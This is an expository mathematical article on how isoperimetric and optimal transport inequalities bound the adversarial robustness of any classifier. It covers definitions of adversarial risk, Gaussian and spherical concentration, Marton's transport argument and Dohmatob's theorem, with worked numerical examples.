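# Isoperimetric and optimal transport inequalities as bounds on adversarial robustness

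## What does it mean to bound a classifier's robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. In the standard case, a change to an image's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice makes a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Many defences have appeared since 2013 and many soon failed, which raised the mathematical question of whether a classifier that resists small changes can exist for a given kind of data.

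An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set grows when we add every point within a given distance of it. Optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one probability distribution onto another, yields inequalities with similar consequences. Both kinds of inequality can be applied to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, where they limit how robust the classifier can be, whatever its design.

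### The error region and its expansion

A set of possible inputs, a distance d between any two of them, and a probability distribution μ from which test inputs are drawn together form a metric probability space. A classifier h gives each input x a label h(x), and the correct label is c(x). The error region E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)} is the set of inputs that h mislabels. Its probability μ(E) is the standard risk, the error rate with no attacker.

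Now let an attacker replace x by any x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ b. The number b is the attacker's budget. The attacker wins by landing in E, and can do so when x already lies within distance b of E. All such points make up the expansion of the error region, E_b = {x : d(x, E) ≤ b}. The adversarial risk is therefore

Risk_b(h, c) = Pr[some x′ within distance b of x lies in E] = μ(E_b),

which is the definition that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, adopt. Setting b = 0 gives back the standard risk. The architecture, the training data and the parameters of the classifier have all dropped out of the formula, and only the set E remains. To limit robustness it is enough to know how slowly a set of given probability can grow.

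The expansion by ε defined above can include points that are more than ε away from every point of the set. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives the example of the interval (0, 1] on the line, whose expansion contains the point −ε. Taking the union of all balls of radius ε around points of the set avoids this, but such a union can fail to have a well-defined probability. The two versions differ only in points at distance exactly ε from the set.

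We can also measure robustness without fixing a budget, by averaging the distance from a random input to the nearest error. This mean distance equals the integral of 1 − μ(E_b) over all b ≥ 0, so it is short when risk rises quickly with the budget. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) describe the phenomenon of adversarial examples as a small μ(E) combined with a small mean distance to E. They trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But a search confined to the inner sphere found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

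### Three definitions of adversarial risk

The literature uses "adversarial risk" for at least three quantities. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by the label that each compares with h(x′), the classifier's answer on the moved input. This label can be the correct label of the moved input, the correct label of the original input, or the classifier's own answer on the original input.

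A small example shows that they differ. The inputs are the four two-bit strings, all equally likely, and the correct label is the string's parity, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The attacker may flip one bit, which always changes the correct label.

| Definition | The attacker succeeds if | Risk when h always answers 0 | Risk when h = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 1 | 0 |
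| Original label | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 0 | 1 |

The classifier that always answers 0 is wrong on half the strings, and every other string is one flip away from one of those, so its error-region risk is 1. Its answer never changes, so its prediction-change risk is 0. The perfect classifier has an error-region risk of 0 and a prediction-change risk of 1. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) use parity on strings of any length to object that the original-label definition makes a classifier identical to the truth maximally vulnerable. They call that definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region one "exact in the ball". Diochnos and colleagues call the original-label version "corrupted instance".

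The definitions also disagree for functions less extreme than parity. A monotone conjunction answers 1 when every bit in some chosen list is 1. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the learned list has 100 bits, and the correct list has only 5. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, changing the classifier's answer takes 50 bit flips on average, whereas reaching an input it misclassifies takes at most 6. Measuring only prediction changes would therefore make this classifier seem far more robust than it is.

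The original-label and error-region definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original inputs and no move within the budget changes the correct label. For imperceptible changes to photographs, both conditions approximately hold. The original-label definition is easier to evaluate because it requires the correct label only at x, which a test set supplies, rather than at every nearby point. But it gives strange results as the budget grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when the attacker can reach the whole space, a constant function has the lowest original-label risk. Under the error-region definition, the classifier with the lowest risk is still the one that always gives the correct label.

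Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, trace some reported conflicts between accuracy and robustness to this confusion. If two nearby points have different correct labels, an accurate classifier must change its answer between them, and the original-label and prediction-change definitions penalise that change. Their stricter definition counts a move as adversarial only if the classifier was right at x and the correct label stays the same at x′. They prove that when a classifier with the lowest possible standard risk supplies the correct labels, minimising a weighted sum of standard and adversarial risk does not reduce accuracy. Under the original-label definition, the same conclusion needs the extra condition that the correct label never changes within the budget.

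All three main definitions remain in use, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) compares them. Readers therefore need to check which definition a result uses, though the geometric argument carries over fairly easily. In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2018) uses the definition based on the original label. For each class k, he expands the set of inputs that the classifier does not label k and measures how much of class k the expanded set covers. The calculation is the same as for the error region, but with a different set and a different distribution. Adversarial risk without a qualifier means the error-region version, μ(E_b).

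### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound on robustness is a limit that no classifier can exceed. A typical bound is that every classifier on a given space with standard risk at least α has adversarial risk at least r at budget b. A better architecture or training method does not help unless it lowers the standard risk or the data violate the bound's assumptions. The condition on standard risk is needed because a perfect classifier has an empty error region, which stays empty when expanded by b.

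A lower bound on robustness is a guarantee about one particular classifier, for instance that no perturbation within the budget changes its output on a given image. Such a guarantee is called a certificate.

Attack experiments give a weaker result than either. If an attack fails on 60% of test images, the network's true robust accuracy is at most 60%, because a stronger attack might succeed on more of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes this point about the standard way of estimating robustness. The figure also applies only to that network and doesn't limit what another could achieve. The theorems, by contrast, may understate robustness in practice, because they establish only that a nearby error exists, and an attacker might lack the computing power or information to find it.

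### What counts as a small perturbation

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how far apart inputs usually are. A perturbation is sublinear if its size, divided by the typical distance between two inputs, tends to zero as the dimension n grows.

The Hamming distance between two strings of n bits is the number of positions in which they differ, which is about n/2 for random strings. Diochnos and colleagues show that, for any classifier with standard risk 0.01 on random strings, roughly 1.17√n bit flips are enough to raise the adversarial risk to one half. As n grows, this number increases but becomes a smaller fraction of the typical distance. It is 37 flips, or 7.4% of the typical distance, for 1,000 bits, and 370 flips, or 0.74%, for 100,000 bits.

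Researchers write this as O(√n), meaning at most a constant times √n. For the sphere of radius 1 they write O(1/√n), which is not a stronger result even though the number is smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute the difference to units. Two random points on the unit sphere are about √2 apart in any high dimension, while distances between random bit strings grow in proportion to n. Dividing every Hamming distance by n makes the typical distance constant, as it is on the sphere, and turns √n into √n/n = 1/√n. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that the unit cube has a Euclidean diameter of √n. A perturbation of constant size is therefore already sublinear there, and its ratio to the diameter is again of order 1/√n.

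A sublinear number of flips can still be noticeable, because sublinearity only describes growth as n increases, and at any fixed n the constants matter. For 784 bits, the number of pixels in an MNIST image of a handwritten digit, the formula above gives about 33 flips, which a person could well notice.

### Couplings, transport cost and relative entropy

The transport approach needs three more notions. A space with two points, p and q, at distance 1 is enough to illustrate all three. Let μ give probability 1/2 to each point, and let ν give 1/4 to p and 3/4 to q.

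A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x follows μ and x′ follows ν. We can read it as a plan for moving probability, where the entry for (p, q) is the amount moved from p to q. Drawing x and x′ independently gives a plan that moves 3/8 from p to q and 1/8 from q to p, so on average it moves probability a distance of 1/2. A better plan leaves everything at q in place and moves 1/4 from p to q. No plan can move less, because q has to gain 1/4.

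The optimal transport cost is this minimum:

T(μ, ν) = min over couplings of the average of cost(x, x′).

With distance as the cost, the answer is the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, which is 1/4 here. With squared distance as the cost, the square root of the answer is the Wasserstein-2 distance W₂, which is 1/2 here.

Relative entropy compares the same two distributions without using the distance between points. For ν relative to μ, it is the sum over all points of ν(x)·log(ν(x)/μ(x)). In the example, this is ¼·log(½) + ¾·log(3/2) ≈ 0.131 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and infinite if ν gives positive probability to a point that has zero probability under μ. Moving p and q ten times further apart would multiply W₁ by ten but leave the relative entropy at 0.131.

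A transport inequality bounds the transport cost in terms of the relative entropy. In the simplest one, Pinsker's inequality, all distinct points are at distance 1 and W₁ is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. In the example this gives 0.25 ≤ 0.256, so the bound is nearly tight. Pinsker's inequality holds for every μ, but, as Dohmatob stresses, the corresponding inequality for W₂ on general spaces holds only for special distributions, including the Gaussian.

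Couplings also describe attackers. An attacker with budget b who modifies inputs from μ produces a new distribution and a coupling that moves probability no further than b. Pydi and Jog use this to translate between attacks on single inputs and shifts of the whole distribution. Transport cost can also give the lowest attainable error rate. If two equally frequent classes produce inputs according to μ and ν, the lowest possible error rate without an attacker is ½(1 − ¼) = 3/8. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) extends the formula to a positive budget by setting the transport cost to 1 for each pair of points more than 2b apart and 0 otherwise.

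### From the 2013 discovery to the 2018 theorems

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean distance, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. In every network they studied, this method found a barely visible change for every sample.

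One small network misclassified only 1.64% of MNIST test digits, but distortions chosen to cause errors, averaging 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label. So the errors were close to the data but occupied very little of the space around it. Many of the deliberately distorted images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors were hard to attribute to chance in a single training run.

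Biggio and colleagues had observed the effect independently, and research on spam filters had considered evasive inputs years before, as Gourdeau and colleagues note. For several years after 2013, researchers published defences and new attacks against them. By 2018, according to Shafahi and colleagues, new attacks had quickly broken most of the published defences, including a whole group presented at a single conference that year.

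The geometric results all appeared in 2018. In January, Gilmer and colleagues proved for their spheres that if a classifier is wrong on a fixed small fraction of points, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is O(1/√n). In February, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derived limits on robustness, under the prediction-change definition, for images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise. In the autumn, Shafahi and colleagues treated spheres and cubes with non-uniform data, Diochnos and colleagues treated bit strings, and Dohmatob introduced transport inequalities to the problem.

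Mahloujifar and colleagues then identified the property the earlier proofs shared, which is concentration of measure, the tendency of any set holding half the probability to lie close to almost everything else. Their theorem covers many more spaces than the sphere, the Gaussian and the hypercube, but with worse constants. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work for a specific family of image networks.

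## Why does a small set of errors lie close to almost every input?

To prove a limit on robustness, we need a lower bound on the adversarial risk μ(E_b) that holds for every set E of a given probability. The tightest such bound, and the shape of the sets that attain it, have been known for decades for the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on a sphere.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

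The oldest isoperimetric problem is to find the region of the plane with the shortest boundary for a given area, and the solution is the disc. Expanding a region by a tiny distance adds a thin band along its boundary, so of all regions with the same area, the disc also gains the least area.

With Gaussian probability in place of area, the answer changes. Let inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, so that the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that one such variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. If E has probability a, then for every b ≥ 0

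μ(E_b) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + b).

Borell proved this inequality in the early 1970s, as did Sudakov and Tsirelson independently (Latała, *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*). Equality holds when E is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This is easy to check, since the half-space of points with first coordinate at most t has probability Φ(t), and expanding it by b moves the boundary to t + b, which raises the probability to Φ(t + b). It is harder to prove that no other shape with the same probability grows more slowly.

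Expanding a ball covers probability faster here than expanding a half-space, even though a ball has the least surface area for its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball around the origin that holds 1% of the probability has a radius of about 53.8, and expanding it by about 1.65 covers half the probability. A half-space with the same 1% must be expanded by 2.33. The ball requires less expansion because a random point's distance from the origin has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, compared with 1 for any single coordinate.

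Latała gives a short derivation from a stronger result, Ehrhard's inequality. For sets A and B, at least one of them convex, let λA + (1−λ)B be the set of all points λx + (1−λ)y with x in A and y in B. Ehrhard's inequality states that

Φ⁻¹(μ(λA + (1−λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(μ(A)) + (1−λ)Φ⁻¹(μ(B)).

Let A be E magnified by 1/λ, and let B be a ball of radius b/(1−λ) around the origin. The combined set on the left is E expanded by b. As λ approaches 1, the first term on the right tends to Φ⁻¹(a). The ball grows without limit, and Φ⁻¹ of its probability grows like its radius, b/(1−λ). The second term multiplies this by 1−λ, so it tends to b. Applying Φ to both sides gives the isoperimetric inequality.

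*Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (2026) lists several other proofs and strengthenings. *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) cites a result of Bobkov and Udre about inputs whose coordinates are independent draws from one symmetric distribution. The result is that half-spaces with boundaries perpendicular to a coordinate axis are always the slowest-growing sets only if that distribution is Gaussian.

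### 1% error in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so this is a natural dimension to try, though the inputs here are Gaussian and not photographs. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of them. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the inequality gives these minimum values for the adversarial risk:

| Budget b | Adversarial risk is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
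| 2.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 4.65 | 99% |

A typical input has norm √3072 ≈ 55, and two typical inputs are about 78 apart. Half of all inputs have an error within a distance of 2.33, which is about 4% of their norm, and 99% have one within about 8%. A perturbation of length 2.33 spread evenly over the coordinates changes each by 0.04 standard deviations.

The inequality does not depend on the dimension. In three dimensions the distance to reach half the inputs would still be 2.33, but this would not be a small perturbation, because the typical norm would be only 1.7. Each extra coordinate increases the norm of the inputs and the distance between them, while the distance to a half-space stays the same because it depends on only one direction.

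This also explains how errors can be both close and rare. Suppose the classifier errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. An attacker who knows this can cause an error by changing only that coordinate. A random perturbation of the same length spreads over all 3,072 coordinates and typically shifts the first by about 0.04, so it almost never causes an error.

If each coordinate has standard deviation σ instead of 1, every distance is multiplied by σ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states the result as an upper bound of −σΦ⁻¹(a) on the median distance to the nearest error, and applies it to random noise around real images.

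The same inequality also limits how many errors can lie more than distance 1 from every correctly classified input. Expanding the set of such errors by 1 keeps it inside the error region, so the original set has probability at most Φ(−2.33 − 1), or about 0.04%. That is less than 5% of all errors, so more than 95% lie within distance 1 of a correctly classified input. Gilmer and colleagues conclude from the corresponding result on the sphere that adversarial examples there have no distinguishing feature a detector could use, because nearly every ordinary error is also a slightly perturbed correct input.

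### Why lowering the error rate helps so little

The error rate enters the bound only through −Φ⁻¹(a), which for small a is roughly √(2 ln(1/a)). This grows extremely slowly as a shrinks:

| Standard risk | Budget that reaches half the inputs | As a share of the typical norm, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% |
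| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 12.7% |

A small set of errors lies close to almost every input because the normal distribution has thin tails. A half-space whose boundary is at distance t from the origin has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2), so doubling t raises this factor to the fourth power. A classifier with the best possible error region would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000 to double the median distance to an error from 2.33 to 4.65. Raising that distance to 55, the typical norm of an input, would require an error rate of around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

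The bound disappears when the error rate is exactly zero, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. This happens for a perfect classifier, and also when the error region is non-empty but has probability zero, such as a single point, which in high dimensions is far from nearly every input. Reducing the error rate to almost zero loosens the bound only a little.

### The sphere

Paul Lévy found the corresponding result for the uniform distribution on the surface of a sphere, where the slowest-growing sets are caps, the parts of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Klartag (2026) states in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions* that if a set of any size is at least as probable as a given cap, its expansion is at least as probable as that cap's expansion.

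In high dimensions, a cap with a small share of the sphere's area can reach almost to the equator, where most of the area lies. On the unit sphere in three dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so a cap with 1% of the area starts at height 0.98, close to the pole. When the dimension n is large, the height is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area therefore starts at height 0.10.

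Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024) show in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere and in the Gauss space* that if a set covers at least half of the sphere in n > 2 dimensions, at most a fraction ½·exp(−nb²/2) of the sphere is more than b away from it. For b = 0.2, this bound is 47% in three dimensions and about 0.002% in 500.

The Gaussian inequality follows from the spherical one as a limit. As n grows, any fixed number of coordinates of a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius √n approach independent standard normal variables, and caps become half-spaces.

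We can also see why large sets must be close together without knowing that caps are optimal. The argument, which Klartag takes from Gromov and Milman, uses midpoints. Let S and T be two sets in the solid ball of radius 1, with every point of S at least b from every point of T. For x in S and y in T, the midpoint satisfies

|(x + y)/2|² = (|x|² + |y|²)/2 − |x − y|²/4 ≤ 1 − b²/4.

All midpoints therefore lie in a smaller ball, which has at most a fraction (1 − b²/4)^(n/2) ≤ exp(−nb²/8) of the original ball's volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the set of midpoints has a volume of at least the geometric mean of the volumes of S and T. If S fills half the ball, T can fill at most 2·exp(−nb²/4) of it. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies next to its surface, so the same conclusion holds on the sphere with different constants.

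### The concentration function and the two-step theorem

The midpoint argument gives no exact shape, only a bound on how much probability can stay far from a large set. That turns out to be all we need. The concentration function of a metric probability space is

α(b) = 1 − the smallest possible μ(S_b) among sets S with μ(S) ≥ ½,

so α(b) is the largest probability that can remain more than b away from a set holding half the probability. For the standard Gaussian, α(b) = 1 − Φ(b). For the sphere, the bound of Aubrun and colleagues gives α(b) ≤ ½·exp(−nb²/2).

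The definition covers only sets with at least half the probability, but an error region E is usually much smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle these smaller regions by dividing the budget into two parts.

1. If μ(E) > α(b₁), then μ(E_b₁) > ½.
2. If in addition α(b₂) ≤ γ, then the adversarial risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − γ.

To prove part 1, suppose instead that E_b₁ has probability at most ½. The set S of all points outside E_b₁ then has probability at least ½, so the definition applies to S, and expanding S by b₁ leaves out at most α(b₁). Since E has more probability than that, some error x must lie in the expansion of S. So there is a point y in S within b₁ of x. But then y is within b₁ of an error and belongs to E_b₁, which contradicts the choice of S. (If S only approaches the distance b₁ from x without attaining it, a budget larger by any amount, however small, repairs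 the argument.)

Part 2 then follows because E_b₁ has more than half the probability, so expanding it by b₂ leaves out a probability of at most α(b₂). By the triangle inequality, every point in the expanded set is within b₁ + b₂ of E.

For the Gaussian with 1% error, α(b) falls to 0.01 at b = 2.33. The theorem therefore bounds the distance to the nearest error by 2.33 for half the inputs and 4.65 for 99%, the same values as the isoperimetric inequality. The bounds are slightly weaker if we have only an upper bound on α. Using ½·exp(−b²/2) in place of 1 − Φ(b) raises them to 2.80 and 5.59.

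A similar theorem bounds the mean distance to the nearest error by (1 − μ(E))·b₁ plus the integral of α. In the Gaussian example, this bound is 2.70, while the true maximum is 2.33, attained when the error set is a half-space.

The proof doesn't use the fact that E consists of errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E can be any undesirable set of inputs, such as those to which a classifier gives a particular wrong label. The proof also doesn't use coordinates or angles, so it applies wherever we can bound α, including many spaces where nobody has identified the slowest-growing sets.

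### The concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested the geometry on networks trained to distinguish their two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their theorem states that if a classifier labels a fraction p ≥ 1/2 of the inner sphere correctly, the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. By the spherical isoperimetric inequality, this mean distance is largest when the errors form a cap. A cap of probability 1 − p starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, and a typical point is near height 0. With 1% error in 500 dimensions, the distance is about 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

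To compare networks with this limit, they trained 60 models, with four runs for each combination of three architectures and five training-set sizes. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and the largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the mean distance by attacking 100 points. The attack moved each point along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed.

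For every architecture, the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for the measured error rate. The theorem alone does not imply this, since it allows errors to be much closer than the maximum. These networks were therefore about as robust as their error rates allowed, and could have become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors. Some measurements were slightly above the maximum, which is possible because the attack does not always find the nearest error and the error rates are estimates.

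The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to measure. They include the network that made no mistakes on 20 million test points yet had errors at a mean distance of 0.18. Ten million of those points were on the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate the geometric limit on the mean distance is about 0.22, and it is higher if the true rate is lower, so this network's errors were somewhat closer than the limit.

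Dimension had the effect the theory predicts. When the same design was trained in 100 dimensions, the mean distance levelled off at around 0.7. In the lower dimensions tested, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although that does not prove there were none.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can have an error rate that is tiny but not zero. It rotates the coordinates, computes a weighted sum of their squares, and classifies a point as "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if and only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 weights were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimate the network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point, the weights that are too high and too low average out. Errors occur only at points that lie unusually far along the badly weighted directions, which an attacker can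 construct. Even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the mean distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.4.

With unlimited training data, all of the same network's weights were in the right range, so it made no errors. But ordinary training does not reliably preserve this state. When training continued from a perfect solution, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps, even as the average test loss kept falling. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the training loss, and errors this rare barely affect it.

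Other methods can also perform almost perfectly on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a classifier from the distances between data points. After training on a modest amount of data, this classifier makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attacker. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails because a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from other points on its own sphere but only 1.64 from points on the inner one.

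The exception for perfect classifiers depends on the error-region definition of adversarial risk. Shafahi and colleagues use the original-label definition and need no assumption about the error rate. Suppose several classes share one sphere, and a classifier assigns class c to at most half of it. The rest of the sphere, where an attacker wants to move members of class c, is then a set of probability at least ½, and a single expansion reaches almost everything. If the density of class c is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, the probability that a random member of the class is correctly labelled and safe at distance b is at most

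V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)b²/2).

In 500 dimensions with b = 0.2, this is below 3% even for V = 1,000. The bound weakens as a class becomes concentrated in a smaller part of the sphere, because V grows. It does not apply to the concentric spheres, where each class lies on its own sphere and the spheres are 0.3 apart.

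## How does optimal transport prove the same thing?

The isoperimetric proofs for the Gaussian and the sphere compare the error region with a half-space or a cap. A proof by optimal transport uses no comparison shape and starts from the transport cost of moving the input distribution μ onto the errors alone. If that cost is low, typical inputs lie close to errors.

### The inequalities T1 and T2

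Write KL(ν‖μ) for the relative entropy of ν relative to μ. The distribution μ satisfies the inequality T1(c) if every distribution ν on the same space obeys

W₁(ν, μ) ≤ √(2c·KL(ν‖μ)),

and it satisfies T2(c) if every ν obeys

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ √(2c·KL(ν‖μ)).

The constant c is a squared distance, and √c acts as a standard deviation. An average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance, so W₁ ≤ W₂, and T2(c) implies T1(c). *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (Gozlan and Léonard, 2010) uses C = 2c in place of c.

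T1 is easy to satisfy for some c. Pinsker's inequality is T1(1/4) for the distance that puts all distinct points 1 apart. If no two points of a space are more than D apart, every distance is at most D times that one, so every distribution on the space satisfies T1(D²/4). Djellout, Guillin and Wu proved, as Gozlan and Léonard report, that on unbounded spaces T1 holds for some c exactly when the average of exp(s·d(x, y)²) over independent inputs x and y is finite for some s > 0. T1 limits robustness only when c is small compared with the squared distance between typical inputs.

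The standard Gaussian satisfies T2(1), which Michel Talagrand proved in 1996. In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Let T be the increasing function that carries μ onto ν, so that the share of μ below x equals the share of ν below T(x). Substituting the change-of-variables formula into the relative entropy and integrating by parts gives, for a standard normal X,

KL(ν‖μ) = ½·E[(T(X) − X)²] + E[T′(X) − 1 − log T′(X)].

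The last term is never negative, because t − 1 ≥ log t for every positive t. The term before it is half the average squared distance that T moves probability, which is at least ½·W₂(ν, μ)². So W₂² ≤ 2·KL. The constant 2 cannot be smaller, because if ν is μ shifted by m, then W₂ = m and KL = m²/2, and the two sides are equal.

### Marton's argument

In 1986 the information theorist Katalin Marton found that a transport inequality implies concentration of measure. Her argument applies directly to the error region E. Suppose μ satisfies T1(c), and let F be the set of inputs outside the expansion E_b. Inputs in F are safe from an attacker with budget b. Assume E and F both have positive probability, and let μ_E and μ_F be μ restricted to E and F, each rescaled to total probability 1.

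1. Every point of F is more than b away from every point of E. Any plan for moving μ_E onto μ_F therefore moves all of the probability further than b, so W₁(μ_E, μ_F) ≥ b.
2. By the triangle inequality, W₁(μ_E, μ_F) ≤ W₁(μ_E, μ) + W₁(μ, μ_F).
3. T1(c) bounds these two costs by √(2c·KL(μ_E‖μ)) and √(2c·KL(μ_F‖μ)).
4. On E, the density of μ_E is 1/μ(E) times that of μ, so KL(μ_E‖μ) = log(1/μ(E)). In the same way, KL(μ_F‖μ) = log(1/μ(F)).

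Together these steps give

b ≤ √(2c·log(1/μ(E))) + √(2c·log(1/μ(F))).

Call the first term on the right b_E. Since μ(F) = 1 − μ(E_b), rearranging gives, for every b ≥ b_E,

1 − μ(E_b) ≤ exp(−(b − b_E)²/(2c)).

Like the proof of the two-step theorem, this proof uses no coordinates, volumes or symmetry, but it handles small error regions in a single step.

### What the argument loses

Transport gives weaker numbers than the exact isoperimetric inequality where both apply. For the standard Gaussian with 1% error, they guarantee the following:

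| Share of inputs with an error within the budget | Budget by exact isoperimetry | Budget by transport |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 | 4.21 |
| 90% | 3.61 | 5.18 |
| 99% | 4.65 | 6.07 |
| 99.9% | 5.42 | 6.75 |

The difference is largest at small budgets. Up to b = 3.03, the transport bound shows only that the adversarial risk is at least the standard risk of 1%. At b = 3.03, the exact inequality shows that it is at least 76%.

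We can see where the bound loses tightness by applying each step of the proof to the worst case. Let E be the half-space where the first coordinate is at least 2.33, and F the half-space where it is at most −2.33. Each has probability 1%, and they are 4.65 apart. The average first coordinate in E is 2.67, so W₁(μ_E, μ_F) is 5.33, and step 1 loses 0.68 by using an average distance instead of the shortest one. Step 2 loses nothing, because an optimal plan from μ_E to μ_F can pass through μ. In step 3, the entropy bound is 3.03 for both W₁(μ_E, μ) and W₁(μ, μ_F), which are actually 2.67 each, so this step loses another 0.74 in total.

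The relative loss shrinks as errors become rarer. If one input in a million is an error and we want all but one in a million inputs to be within reach of an error, transport gives a budget of 10.51 and exact isoperimetry gives 9.51.

### Dohmatob's theorem

Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, applies Marton's argument to one class at a time. Suppose the inputs of class k follow a distribution that satisfies T2(σ²). The distance runs along the set of inputs that the class can produce, as the distance between two cities runs along the surface of the Earth. Let err be the probability that the classifier gives a member of class k some other label. If err is positive, define the critical budget

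b_k = σ·√(2·log(1/err)).

For b ≥ b_k, the probability that a member of the class keeps its correct label under every attack within the budget is at most

exp(−(b − b_k)²/(2σ²)).

Beyond the critical budget b_k, robust accuracy therefore falls at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. At 2b_k it is no higher than err, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on the class without an attacker has at most 1% accuracy against an attacker with that budget. For a Gaussian class, σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction, which Dohmatob calls the natural noise level of the problem. Several curvature conditions guarantee T2 for other distributions.

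The theorem assumes nothing about the other classes, such as how many there are or how close they are. An attacker who moves along the set of class-k inputs reaches only inputs that the class can produce, so the original-label and error-region definitions agree if no input can belong to two classes. The bound also applies to attackers who can move a limited straight-line distance, because the straight line between two points is never longer than a path along the set.

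To bound the mean distance to the nearest error, we integrate the probability that the distance exceeds b over all b. Up to b_k the probability is at most 1, and the Gaussian tail beyond b_k adds at most σ√(π/2). This gives

mean distance ≤ σ·(√(2·log(1/err)) + √(π/2)),

which is 4.29 for σ = 1 and 1% error. The formula displayed in the theorem itself omits the 2 under the first root, although the proof contains it. Without the 2 the bound would be false. A Gaussian class with errors in a half-space of probability one in a billion has a mean distance of 6.00, and the misprinted formula would allow only 5.81.

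A shorter argument removes the term √(π/2). Any plan for moving the class distribution onto its errors takes each input to some error, so the average distance moved is at least the mean distance to the nearest error. By the transport inequality, the smallest average distance over all such plans is at most b_k. So for σ = 1 and 1% error, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most 3.03, while the true maximum is 2.33. On the sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, where σ is about 0.045, the same argument gives 0.14 and exact isoperimetry gives 0.10.

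### Shifts of the whole distribution

Dohmatob extends the theorem to an adversary who can replace the data distribution with any other within Wasserstein-1 distance b, without changing the labels or class frequencies. This budget limits the average displacement, so the adversary can move some inputs far and leave others where they are. An attacker who moves every input by at most b is a special case. Accuracy under the worst shift is therefore no higher than ordinary robust accuracy, so every upper bound on robust accuracy applies here too.

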